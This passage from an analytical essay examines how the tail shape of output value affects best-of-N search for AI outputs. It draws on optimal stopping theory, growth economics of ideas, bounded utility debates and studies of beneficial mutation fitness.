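The main example in *Economies of Extremes* shows how easily the effect of large stakes can be confused with the effect of a heavy tail. A venture-capital firm evaluated about 700 deals, funded 35, and turned away another 66 interesting ones because it had no time to look at them. If the investors can recognize the best deals and deal values have a power-law tail with α = 2.5, evaluating 9% more deals should raise the value of the top 35 by about 3.5%. For an average fund of $151 million, that is worth $5.3 million, at a cost of less than $500,000.

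The extra evaluations clearly pay, but they would also pay under an exponential tail, where the same 9% increase would raise the value of the top 35 by about 2.2%, or $3.3 million. The shape of the tail matters less here than the low cost of evaluating a deal, which is a few thousand dollars for a fund worth $151 million.

### The unit of value

All of these answers depend on the scale we use to measure V. If we measure the Pareto outputs with α = 2 by the logarithm of their value, they have an exponential distribution with mean 1/2, and a cost of 0.001 per draw makes the optimal N 500. If we measure them by percentile, they are uniform between 0 and 1, and the same cost makes the optimal N 31.

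The outputs are the same each time, but what a cost of 0.001 means depends on the scale. On the percentile scale, it is a tenth of a percentage point in rank, and the user values a move from the 50th percentile to the 51st as much as a move from the 99th to the top.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026), for example, converts every reward to its percentile among the model's responses to the same prompt, then subtracts a penalty for generation and waiting time. The conversion is reasonable because reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, so their raw scores have no fixed scale and it is unclear what subtracting a penalty from one would mean. But it also makes value uniformly distributed, whatever the original distribution, so a system built this way will treat very large searches as wasteful even where the best output is worth a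 thousand ordinary ones.

The comparison is sound when value and cost are in the same units. A company that pays for computing in dollars should measure V by what an output is worth to it in dollars. Logarithms are appropriate only if the user cares about proportional improvement, and percentiles only if the user cares about rank.

### Stopping when an output is good enough

A user who can watch the results come in doesn't have to fix N in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply a classical rule for searches of this kind: stop as soon as the best output exceeds the level τ at which

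E[max(V − τ, 0)] = c.

At τ, one more draw is expected to gain exactly what it costs.

With c = 0.001, τ is about 0.955 for uniform value, 6.9 for the exponential and 1,000 for the Pareto with α = 2. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, note that the chance of accepting any given draw is √(2c) in the uniform case and c in the exponential one, and that the searcher holds out for a higher percentile when tails are fatter. At this value of c, the searcher accepts one draw in 22 for the uniform, one in 1,000 for the exponential and one in a million for the Pareto.

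Under this rule, the expected value net of costs equals τ. For the exponential, this net value is 6.9, compared with 6.5 for the best fixed N. For the Pareto, it is 1,000, compared with 785. Kalayci and colleagues tested an adaptive version on two datasets of human preferences, and it matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer generations.

But drawing outputs one at a time is slow. If each takes ten seconds, 1,000 draws take almost three hours and a million take about 116 days. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches. Their method generates the first batch in parallel, and generates a second only if the best output so far is poor enough and the first batch finished quickly enough.

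### The price of stopping early

Apart from computing costs, a user may want to stop well short of the best N to avoid outputs that manipulate the rater. If one output in a million can do this, as in the previous section's example, a search of 785,000 has a better than even chance of including one, while a search of 100 has a chance of one in 10,000. The next table shows how much value the smaller search would lose if the scorer were perfect. Net value is the expected best minus the cost of all the draws, at 0.001 each.

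| True value V | Best N | Net value at best N | Net value at N = 100 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 31 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 95% |
| Standard normal | 320 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 78% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1, median 1 | 12,500 | 40 | 13.5 | 34% |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 785,000 | 785 | 17.6 | 2% |

Stopping at 100 samples loses very little if value is normally distributed, and if it is uniform, the user should have stopped even sooner. Under the Pareto distribution, stopping there gives up nearly all the value that further sampling could add. A heavy tail of value also protects selection against errors, so stopping early loses the most where large searches are safest. Errors are most likely to dominate selection when value is light-tailed, and stopping early loses little in that case.

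A user who doesn't know the tail's shape can lose a lot by drawing too many outputs or too few. Drawing 785,000 when value is exponential costs 785 and yields an output worth about 14, while stopping at 1,000 when value is Pareto gives up about 730.

The early draws help tell these two cases apart. The best of 1,000 is typically around 7 under the exponential and 38 under the Pareto, and the Pareto's best has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being below 10. A user could start with a small search and continue only if the records keep getting larger.

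But a sample of n draws cannot rule out a jackpot much rarer than one in n. Suppose one output in a million is worth 10,000 and the rest are worth almost nothing. Each draw is then worth about 0.01 on average, ten times its cost, yet a user who makes 100,000 draws still has a 90% chance of seeing nothing of value. Kalayci and colleagues face the same limit. Their method learns the stopping level from the draws, but only within an assumed family of distributions (the exponentials, in their worked example), and they note that no stopping rule can guarantee good results if the distribution could be anything.

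## Why the value of ideas might or might not be heavy-tailed

A small sample is unlikely to include a rare, very valuable output, so a user deciding how long to search also needs some idea of how valuable outputs arise. Three common arguments for a heavy tail are that the factors behind an idea's value multiply, that one idea can serve many users at once, and that some results make others possible. Each argument's premises hold for some searches but not others.

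### When factors multiply

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that publication counts at research laboratories were roughly lognormal. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes one of his explanations, which is that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper, such as thinking of a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and persisting through a journal's revisions. If the publication rate is the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle, a scientist who is 50% better than average at all eight publishes about 26 times as much as the average scientist (1.5^8).

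The value of an idea might also be a product of factors, such as the importance of the problem, the chance that the idea is right, and the size of the effect. If there are many independent factors, their product is approximately lognormal.

With only five factors, the result depends on how the factors are distributed. The table shows the value that only one output in 100, 10,000 or a million exceeds, as a multiple of the median. The uniform factors lie between 0 and 1, and σ is the standard deviation of a factor's logarithm.

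| How five factors combine | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, uniform factors | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Product, uniform factors | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| Product, lognormal factors, σ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Product, lognormal factors, σ = 0.45 | 10 | 42 | 119 |

The first row is the standard objection. When contributions add up, their total has a nearly normal distribution, and the value of many plans is a total of this kind. For example, a proposal that bundles five separate savings is worth their sum.

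The third row shows that multiplying factors does little to make the tail heavier if each factor varies little. John D. Cook's *Achievement is not normal* makes the same point about lognormals, which are close to normal when σ is small.

In the second row, value climbs quickly and then approaches a ceiling at 107 times the median. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, derived the distribution for a product of any number n of uniform factors and found that its maximum is 2^n times the mean. Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, compared this distribution with the publication counts of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts*, the most prolific of whom had 346 papers. A product of eight bounded factors fitted the whole range, while a power law and a lognormal both predicted too many papers at the top. Zener chose eight by looking at the most prolific author,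 so some of the agreement at the top is automatic. Still, data can look heavy-tailed through most of their range and then fall below a heavy-tailed curve at the top.

Shockley's factors differ between scientists, but if one model answers the same prompt 10,000 times, its general skill and the importance of the problem stay the same, so only the remaining factors can spread the values out. *Leaky Pipelines* notes that improving several stages of a multiplicative process turns the others into a severe bottleneck. Similarly, if a system writes and codes well every time, fewer factors vary, which should make the tail thinner. A prompt that lets the system choose the problem would restore some of the variation.

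The factors may also trade off against each other. For example, ambitious ideas may be less likely to work. If every pair of factors in the last row has logarithms with a correlation of −0.1, the one-in-10,000 output is worth 18 times the median instead of 42.

### One idea, many users

A single idea, such as a sorting algorithm, can be used on every computer in the world. If an idea's value is its benefit per use times its number of uses, and the number of uses ranges from ten to a billion, value can be heavy-tailed even if the benefit per use is not. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) lists scalable output with no ceiling as one cause of heavy-tailed performance, giving the example of a book, which can sell any number of copies with no further work by the author.

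But the number of uses often depends on the circumstances rather than on which idea is drawn. Suppose a company asks an AI for 10,000 ways to cut its electricity bill. A 2% saving is worth a hundred times more on a bill of $100 million than on a bill of $1 million. But all 10,000 candidates apply to the same bill, so its size multiplies every value by the same constant and leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. A larger bill justifies a longer search only because it makes each percentage point saved worth more.

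If the prompt doesn't specify a field, the candidates differ in how widely people could use them, and their value can be heavy-tailed because the number of uses is. The scorer then has to judge quality and also predict adoption, which can be very hard. The basic idea behind PCR, now the standard way to copy DNA, appeared in print about a decade before biologists adopted it.

### Results that open up others

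Some results are valuable mainly because of what they lead to. A simple model is a family tree in which each result leads directly to a random number of new results (Poisson-distributed with mean m), and the value of the first result is the number of results in the tree.

If each result leads to one more on average (m = 1), tree size has a power-law tail with α = 1/2, which is extremely heavy. About one result in 13 starts a tree of more than 100 results, and one in 40 starts a tree of more than 1,000. If m = 0.9, these chances fall to about one in 60 and one in 100,000, because the tail is exponential whenever m is below 1. So the argument holds only if the average result in a field leads to almost exactly one more, or to more than one until the field runs out.

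Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, attribute pure power laws in individual output to self-organized criticality, a process in which a system drives itself to a critical point. It is unclear whether research works this way.

Even then, the first result may not deserve credit for the whole tree. If someone else would have found it a year later, its discoverer contributed a one-year head start. If head starts were equally long for all results, the tail would be just as heavy. But many people look for results that would obviously open up a field, so the results with the largest trees may have the shortest head starts, which would make the tail lighter.

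### Impact without quality

Impact can be heavy-tailed when quality is not, because work that is already well known attracts more attention. Herbert Simon described a process of this kind in 1955. Applied to citations, each new citation goes to an uncited paper with probability p, and otherwise to an already cited paper chosen in proportion to its existing citations. This produces a power law with α = 1/(1 − p), so α is 2 when p = 1/2, even though every paper is equally good. This also makes it hard to infer the cause from the shape of the tail, as Joo and colleagues hope to do. Mitzenmacher (2003), in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, found that similar models can produce either distribution. For example, a quantity that changes by random percentages tends toward a lognormal, but adding a floor that it can't fall below can turn this into a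 power law.

Luck causes a similar problem. As 80,000 Hours points out, a lottery has heavy-tailed outcomes although every ticket has the same chance of winning. If an idea's eventual impact is its quality multiplied by later luck, even an ideal scorer can rank ideas only by quality, so a heavy tail that comes from luck doesn't help selection.

Performance isn't all luck, since scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, predict later publications. 80,000 Hours guesses that future output is heavy-tailed in some important fields, but usually less so than past data suggest. This seems reasonable for careers, but the case is weaker for single ideas, which are what best-of-N chooses between.

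80,000 Hours also suggests guessing "heavy" when unsure, because combining a heavy tail with a thin one gives a heavy tail. This is right about expected value but can mislead a user who runs only one search. Suppose there is a 1% chance that value is Pareto with α = 2 and a 99% chance that it is standard normal. The expected value of the best of a million outputs is then about 23, and nearly four-fifths of that comes from the 1% case. But there is a 99% chance that the user's best output is worth about 5.

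### Kortum's argument for a power law

Growth economists have argued for decades about how heavy-tailed the value of ideas is. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) set out to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

In Kortum's model, researchers draw production techniques from a fixed distribution. The economy uses the best technique found so far for each product, and a new technique earns a patent only if it beats that one. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version, gives the reasoning in three steps:

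1. The chance of a record after K draws is about 1/K, whatever the tail. If research and K both grow at the same constant percentage rate, records therefore arrive at a constant rate.
2. Productivity also grows at a constant percentage rate. The average record must therefore be the same percentage improvement whether the old best was 10 or 1,000.
3. For this, Kortum requires that the whole distribution of percentage improvements be the same at every level. With a minimum value of 1, the tail function F̄ must then satisfy F̄(xy) = F̄(x)·F̄(y) for all x and y above 1, and only a power law does.

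If the number of draws grows at rate g, the best technique improves at rate g/α.

In Kortum's model, α is probably too large for extreme selection to help much. Productivity in the model rises by 1/α percent when the stock of past research rises by 1%. Kortum reports that estimates of this percentage are generally below 0.1, which would put α above 10. At α = 10, the best of a million draws is only 1.6 times as valuable as the best of 10,000, compared with ten times at α = 2.

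Kortum notes that with parameters in this range, industrial research would account for only 10% to 20% of productivity growth. If research instead accounts for all of it, α is lower. Sixfold growth over 40 years is about 4.5% a year, so productivity growth of 1.5% a year would imply α = 3. The best of a million draws would then beat the best of 10,000 by a factor of 4.6. Even if Kortum is right about the power law, very large searches might still gain little for their size.

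### Thin tails and many more draws

Jones doubted that growth needs such a strong assumption. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and N ingredients can form 2^N recipes. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of these combinations are bad, like chicken ice cream. Jones's answer is that growth can continue even if most are bad, as long as there are enough combinations.

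Suppose the value of a recipe is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The best of K recipes is then worth about ln K. If K grows at a constant percentage rate, the value of the best recipe rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth fades toward zero. But if K = 2^N, where N is the number of ingredients, the best recipe is worth about 0.69·N. Productivity, taken as the value of the best recipe, then grows at the same percentage rate as N. If recipe values are normally distributed instead, productivity grows at about half that rate.

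Combinatorial search gives steady growth for only some distributions. With a lognormal, growth keeps accelerating. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has an even thinner tail than the normal, and with it the best idea improves only by constant amounts.

Jones cites evidence that combinations matter in practice. In the 1800s, half of US patents combined existing technologies in a new way, and in recent decades more than three-quarters have done so. But some growth models still need a fat tail. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), new workers inherit the skills of existing experts, and lasting growth depends on a sufficiently fat tail in the initial distribution of skill.

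### What the patent counts can tell us

Jones proposed testing whether the value of ideas is heavy-tailed by looking at how many records steady growth needs. A constant flow of records is enough if ideas are Pareto, because each record is a large improvement, but the flow has to rise every year if ideas are thin-tailed, because each improvement is small.

Kortum's model was built around a flat series. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. Later data look very different:

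- **All US patents.** In 2019 the patent office granted 390,000, of which 186,000 were of US origin.
- **Breakthrough patents.** These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Their number rose fourfold from 1900 to 1980 and about eightfold from 1980 to 2002. From 1950 to 2002 it grew by 3.9% a year, or 2.0% without computers and electronics.
- **Technology classes.** From 1950 to 1990, patenting grew in 121 of 129 classes, by a weighted average of 3.6% a year.
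- **Academic publications.** Since 1970 these have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year, depending on the database.

Jones concludes that the evidence fits thin tails better, but concedes that none of these measures is perfect. The flat series has clearly ended, though it is less clear that thin tails are the reason.

Much of the rise in patents came after legal reforms changed what counts as a patent. The count of breakthrough patents is meant to avoid this problem, but it was also fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose sharply. Publications match the theory less closely than patents do, since a paper doesn't have to beat the best existing idea to appear in a journal.

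Kortum and Jones also differ on whether to count foreign inventors' patents. Kortum left them out because they mostly don't result from US research, but acknowledged that including them would produce an upward trend. Jones includes them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. But even the number of US-origin patents more than quadrupled between 1985 and 2019.

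The economy may also be making more kinds of products over time. In Kortum's model, the number of kinds is fixed, and the flow of patents is proportional to it. If the number of kinds grew by 3% a year, the flow of patents could also grow by about 3% a year, with the same Pareto tail and the same productivity growth.

The test also does little to rule out a lognormal, which is heavy-tailed too. Jones calculates that steady growth with lognormal ideas needs K to grow like exp((gt)²), where g is a constant and t is time. The flow of records equals the growth rate of K, which is then 2g²t, so it rises linearly with time. Rising patent counts are therefore evidence against a Pareto tail with a fixed number of products, but not against heavy tails in general.

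If ideas are thin-tailed, the percentage gap between the best technique and the second-best shrinks over time. The owner of the best technique can then charge only slightly more than a competitor, so profit margins shrink, as do productivity differences between firms. If ideas follow a Pareto distribution, all of these stay stable. Jones sees this problem with thin tails as a reason to look for a new theory of margins. Until someone finds one, the problem counts somewhat in favor of heavier tails.

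### More candidates need more evaluation

For a search by AI, Jones's result means that a huge number of candidates can substitute for a heavy tail. The substitution is expensive. Suppose a laboratory has the best of 10,000 proposals and wants one twice as valuable. In total, it would need about:

- 40,000 proposals if value is Pareto with α = 2
- 220,000 if value is lognormal with σ = 1
- 180 million if value is exponential
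- 80 trillion if value is normal with mean 0

An AI might be able to write 180 million proposals, but a person who spent five minutes scoring each one would need more than 7,000 working years. Scoring 40,000 proposals at the same rate would take less than two working years.

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) applies the combinatorial argument to AI and stresses that even a small increase in access to knowledge can massively increase the number of possible ideas. The value of the best idea rises much more slowly. Going from 100 ingredients to 101 doubles the number of recipes, but if recipe values are exponentially distributed, the best one improves by only about 1%, even when someone can evaluate them all.

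Jones asks whether researchers could evaluate so many recipes. Perhaps only the good ideas take time to evaluate, and people can dismiss bad ones, such as chicken ice cream, at once. Chess grandmasters, similarly, often find the best move among a vast number of lines without examining most of them. Jones also notes that research teams have grown, possibly because evaluating the best recipes now takes more people.

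Quick rejection would solve the problem of cost, but the researchers in Jones's model also learn each recipe's productivity without error. Real filters make mistakes, and a thin tail of value offers little protection against them. If one bad proposal in a million can fool the filter completely, a search through 180 million lets in about 180 of them. With α = 2 and 40,000 proposals, the laboratory would probably not encounter any. So a search that relies on testing many proposals needs a scorer that is both cheap and very hard to fool, such as a proof checker for mathematics.

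It may be possible to search combinations with fewer tests. Jones treats the values of different recipes as independent, so testing one gives no information about the others. At the other extreme, if a recipe's value were just the sum of its ingredients' values, 100 tests of single ingredients would identify the best of all 2^100 recipes. Real problems presumably lie in between, and an AI that learns from earlier scores could search far more possibilities than it evaluates. Its outputs would then not be independent draws from one distribution, so the best-of-N formulas would not apply.

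## Whether value has a ceiling

The previous section gave reasons to expect the value of ideas to vary widely, but even a distribution that looks heavy-tailed over a wide range can have a maximum. How much the maximum matters depends on how far below it ordinary outputs lie, and on how large the scorer's errors are compared with that distance.

### Four kinds of ceiling

Some tasks have only right and wrong answers. A proof is either correct or incorrect, so its value V is 1 or 0. If a model gets one attempt in ten right and a proof checker can identify the correct ones, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct proof. The 45th attempt raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point.

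Other tasks have a technical optimum. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and a comparison between two items at best halves the number of orders still possible. In the worst case, any method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is about 18.49 million for a list of a million. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 18.95 million, so an AI looking for a better one could save at most 2.4%. (The limit applies only to comparisons. Radix sort, which places numbers by their digits, doesn't make any.)

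A benefit can also stop growing once it has met the need. The company that wanted to cut its electricity bill can save at most the whole bill, and a treatment can't save more people than the disease would have killed. Benefits often approach these ceilings gradually, with each further improvement helping a little less than the one before.

Finally, outputs and resources are finite. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences in their experiments at more than 10^2000. V therefore has a maximum, but it can still be effectively heavy-tailed in the sense of the first section. No search will come close to exhausting 10^2000 texts. A search would reach the limits on resources sooner, especially if the tail is heavy. Suppose every idea is worth at least $1,000 and none can be worth more than $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. If values otherwise follow a power law with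 α = 2, only one idea in 10^22 would reach the limit. With α = 1 it would be one in 100 billion, and with α = 1/2, the index in the family-tree model of the previous section, one in 316,000.

### Selection when value is bounded

Suppose V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error X is independent of it. An output worth v passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − v. Selection weights the density of V at each v by P(X ≥ t − v), so the distribution of V among the outputs that pass depends on the shape of X's tail near t.

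If the error X is very light-tailed, selection drives V to its maximum. The argument is the same as for unbounded V, but the condition on the error is stricter. For unbounded V, P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) had to tend to 0 as t grows. Here a step of 1 would span the entire range of V, so P(X > t + ε) / P(X > t) must tend to 0 for every ε > 0. Normal errors meet this condition.

With an exponential error of rate λ, the chance of passing is e^(−λ(t − v)) for any threshold t of 1 or more. This equals e^(−λt) · e^(λv). The first factor is the same for all outputs and cancels, so selection multiplies the density of V by e^(λv), whatever the threshold. The expected value of the survivors is

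1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

For λ = 1, selection raises the mean value to at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a random output. The mean reaches 0.58 at t = 1, where 63% of outputs still pass, and stays there as t increases. A user therefore gets the full benefit of selection by discarding the worst-scoring 37%.

If the error is subexponential and t is large, an error is almost as likely to exceed t as t − v. Selection then multiplies the density by nearly the same factor everywhere, and the gain disappears in the limit. The table shows the expected true value of the outputs the user keeps.

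| Error X | Top half | Top 1% | Top 0.01% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pareto error, which has the heaviest tail, gives the worst result for a user who keeps one in a hundred outputs, but the best result for a user who keeps half, because most Pareto errors are close to their minimum and barely change the ranking.

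The first row reaches the ceiling only in theory. The user would have to keep one output in 8 × 10^19 to raise the expected value to 0.89. But the errors in the table are larger than the range of V. If the normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, the top 1% of outputs have an average value of 0.95, so extreme search is unnecessary. Under a ceiling, a more accurate scorer usually helps more than more samples do.

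A better model can also make selection less useful. The gain from selection is about λ times the variance of V when errors are exponential and the gain is small. Suppose the model improves until all its outputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The variance falls by a factor of 100, and with λ = 1 selection adds less than 0.001 to an average of 0.95.

Users with heavy-tailed errors can protect themselves by capping the score. In the Pareto row, a user who treats every score above 2 as a 2, and picks at random among tied outputs, gets an expected value of 0.61 for any large N. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and that researchers who train AI on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can give good and excellent outputs the same score, which is a serious loss unless value is bounded.

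### The ceiling can come from the scale

Suppose an AI proposes ways to speed up a program, and the speedup S follows a power law with α = 1 and a minimum of 1. Half of the proposals at least double the speed, and one in a thousand makes the program at least a thousand times faster. Whether the value of these proposals is heavy-tailed depends on how we measure it. The speedup itself is heavy-tailed. Its logarithm is exponential with mean 1, which is on the boundary between heavy and light tails. The fraction of running cost saved is 1 − 1/S, which is uniform between 0 and 1 and therefore bounded.

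The right scale depends on what the user will do with the faster program. A company with a fixed amount of work to run cares about the cost saved, and raising the speedup from a hundredfold to a thousandfold saves only another 0.9% of the original bill. A laboratory that has a fixed budget and can always use more runs cares about S itself, because the same increase lets it do ten times as many.

Money and utility differ in a similar way. Economists often model the utility of wealth w as w^(1−η)/(1−η), or as log w when η = 1, where η measures how quickly extra money loses its importance. If wealth follows a power law with index α, utility at η = 1/2 follows one with index 2α, so its tail is lighter. At η = 1 utility is exponentially distributed, and when η is above 1 it has a ceiling. With α = 1 and η = 2, utility is uniform after rescaling, like the cost savings.

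Diminishing returns apply to money that goes to one person. To a single owner, $100 million is worth less than 100 times as much as $1 million. But a benefit of $100 to each of a million people is worth 100 times as much as the same benefit to each of 10,000. So if an idea's value is heavy-tailed because the number of users is, the tail stays heavy when value is measured in utility instead of money. Diminishing returns thin the tail only if the extreme values come from enormous gains per person.

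The case for a linear scale is even stronger when value is measured in lives saved. On a logarithmic scale, a plan that saves 10,000 people counts for only twice as much as one that saves 100, and few people would accept that.

### Should utility be bounded?

Some philosophers argue that even the value of lives, or of the whole future, should count toward decisions only up to a limit. The reason is what happens without one. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

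- It is reckless, and gives up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- It is timid, and sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The argument starts with a guaranteed benefit and trades it for one that is a thousand times as good but 1% less likely. That seems a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 2,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about one in 540 million. Someone who accepts every trade and ranks options transitively must prefer this tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the guaranteed one, which is reckless, while refusing any of the trades is timid.

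A bounded utility function leads to timidity. If a sure outcome already has 99.5% of the maximum utility, a 99% chance of any other outcome is worth less, no matter how good that outcome is. Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. A person would be too timid if they let themselves run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and too reckless if they borrowed £20,000 from a loan shark in the hope of winning tomorrow's lottery.

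The dispute bears on best-of-N because a search under a heavy tail can be reckless in this sense. If V is Pareto with α = 1, its mean is infinite, and a user who maximizes expected value should never stop drawing, however much value each draw subtracts. If the user's utility is 1 − 1/V, that utility is uniformly distributed, and when each draw subtracts 0.001 from it, the best N is 31, as an earlier section calculated. Best-of-N can't take the third option, giving up transitivity, because keeping the highest of N numbers requires a consistent ranking.

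The main objection to a bound is that it can favor a plan that gives everyone affected worse odds. Suppose there are two plans for treating a million patients. The first has a 51% chance of curing everyone and otherwise cures no one. The second is certain to cure half of them, chosen at random. Every patient has a better chance under the first plan, but a decision-maker whose utility has nearly reached its limit at half a million cures would choose the second. One can defend that choice as a reasonable aversion to the 49% risk of curing no one, though it is harder to justify to the patients.

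Another response is to keep value unbounded and ignore very small probabilities. This rule is ambiguous under repeated sampling. A one-in-a-million output has a negligible chance of appearing in a single draw but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million draws, so the user has to decide whether the rule applies to each draw or to the whole search.

Whether value has a ceiling hardly matters for most uses of AI. If the ceiling is high enough to account for the lives of everyone on Earth, the value function is practically a straight line over the range that a better sorting routine or a cheaper alloy could reach. The ceiling does matter in the case Thomas and Kwa had in mind, where V is how much a plan contributes to the whole future.

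### What beneficial mutations look like

Evolution also produces random variants and keeps the successful ones, so the fitness of mutants offers some evidence about tails. If an organism already suits its environment, few mutations can improve it, and those few lie in the extreme upper tail of the fitness distribution. Extreme value theory, the statistics of such tails, allows three shapes above a high threshold. The generalized Pareto distribution describes all three with one shape parameter, κ. The tail is exponential if κ = 0, a power law with tail exponent α = 1/κ if κ is positive, and bounded if κ is negative (uniform at κ = −1).

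Biologists had mostly assumed that the fitness effects of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution. Rokyta, Beisel and colleagues (2008), in *Beneficial Fitness Effects Are Not Exponential for Two Viruses*, tested this on nine beneficial mutations in one virus and 16 in another. For both, they rejected the exponential in favor of a bounded tail. Their estimates of κ were −1.06 and −1.00, so large improvements were about as common as small ones. The samples are small, but the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals, −0.57 and −0.63, were still well below zero.

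Here too, whether a ceiling appears depends on the scale. The researchers measured fitness as a logarithm, which they consider the right measure for organisms that reproduce continuously. For the second virus, the figures are logarithms of the number of offspring after a day. If we convert them back to counts, the best of the 16 mutants has about four times the average number of offspring. The best of 16 draws from an exponential distribution would be about 3.4 times the mean on average, so the ceiling is no longer visible on this rough check.

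Rokyta and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns could produce the ceiling. For example, a mutation can greatly improve a virus's ability to attach to its host while the benefit to fitness levels off. As with the saturating need described at the beginning of this section, a heavy-tailed trait can then give a bounded advantage.

Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*, found a heavy tail instead. They collected 48 mutations that make a bacterial enzyme more effective against the antibiotic cefotaxime. The best mutant tolerated 27 times the dose that the original did. Their estimates of κ for resistance were mostly between 0.5 and 1, which corresponds to a power law with α between 1 and 2, and the tail remained heavy when they left out the best mutant.

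They then calculated how much each mutation helps a cell to survive at a given dose. This advantage has a maximum, since a cell can do no better than survive and divide in every generation. At the lowest dose, the distribution of advantages among the 48 mutants appeared bounded or exponential. At higher doses, a heavy tail fitted better, which shows that a bounded quantity can be effectively heavy-tailed. It also suggests that the same set of candidate solutions could look bounded on an easy test and heavy-tailed on a hard one.

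Most other studies have found something close to an exponential. In *Quantifying the Evolutionary Constraints and Potential of Hepatitis C Virus NS5A Protein*, Dai, Du and colleagues (2021) measured 1,565 single changes to a viral protein, of which only 37 were beneficial without a drug. Larger doses of an antiviral drug made more of the changes beneficial and increased the size of the benefits, but the researchers still could not reject an exponential tail. *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports no significant departure from an exponential even when the starting fitness was 20% to 30% lower, and notes that the theory makes no prediction for an organism that starts out badly adapted.

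An exponential distribution among observed mutations may also reflect how evolution works more than which mutations were available. In Barlukova and Rouzine's model (*The evolutionary origin of the universal distribution of mutation fitness effect*, 2021), an exponential emerges in the long run whatever the underlying distribution.

Each of these studies concerns one small change to a working design. Over many rounds of selection, improvements become rarer. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues inserted mutations throughout the genomes of *E. coli* bacteria and of their descendants 50,000 generations later. The share of clearly beneficial mutations fell from 0.9% to 0.5%, and the upper tail of the distribution of fitness effects became shorter and closer to exponential.

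Whether fitness itself then reaches a ceiling is less clear. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, called a plateau in a constant environment the most consistent finding of more than two decades of experiments. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested this on the same long-running *E. coli* experiment. They compared two curves fitted to the first 50,000 generations, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

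- with a ceiling at 1.70, w = 1 + 0.7007·t/(t + 4431)
- without a ceiling, w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095

Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the bacteria's fitness rose by 5.1%. The first curve, which has a ceiling at 1.70, implies a gain of 1.3%, and the second, which has no ceiling, implies 3.9%. The ceiling at 1.70 is therefore wrong, although a higher one could still exist. Even without a ceiling, fitness would rise slowly. The second curve gives a fitness of 2.3 after a million generations and only 4.3 after a billion.

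The comparison with AI is loose, because two outputs from a language model can differ in every respect at once, while these mutants differ from their parent in one place. The finding that carries over best is that the shape of the tail changes with the difficulty of the environment, the quality of the starting point and the scale of measurement, so it isn't a fixed property of the thing being varied.

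### When outputs can do great harm

So far we have looked only at the upper end of V. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive altruism* that the usual reasons for believing the best charitable projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones also support a heavy tail of harm. The arguments in the previous section seem to support one too. A flawed algorithm can run on every computer in the world, just as a good one can, and a dangerous discovery can lead to others.

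Whether selection screens out harmful outputs depends first on the tail of the error. Suppose that 1% of outputs have a value of −10, the rest are worth 0, and the error is independent of value. To pass a threshold t, a harmful output needs an error of at least t + 10, while any other output needs only t. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 3, a harmful output needs an error of at least 13 standard deviations, which will not happen in practice. With exponential errors of mean 1, a harmful output is about 1/22,000 as likely to pass as any other output, at any positive threshold.

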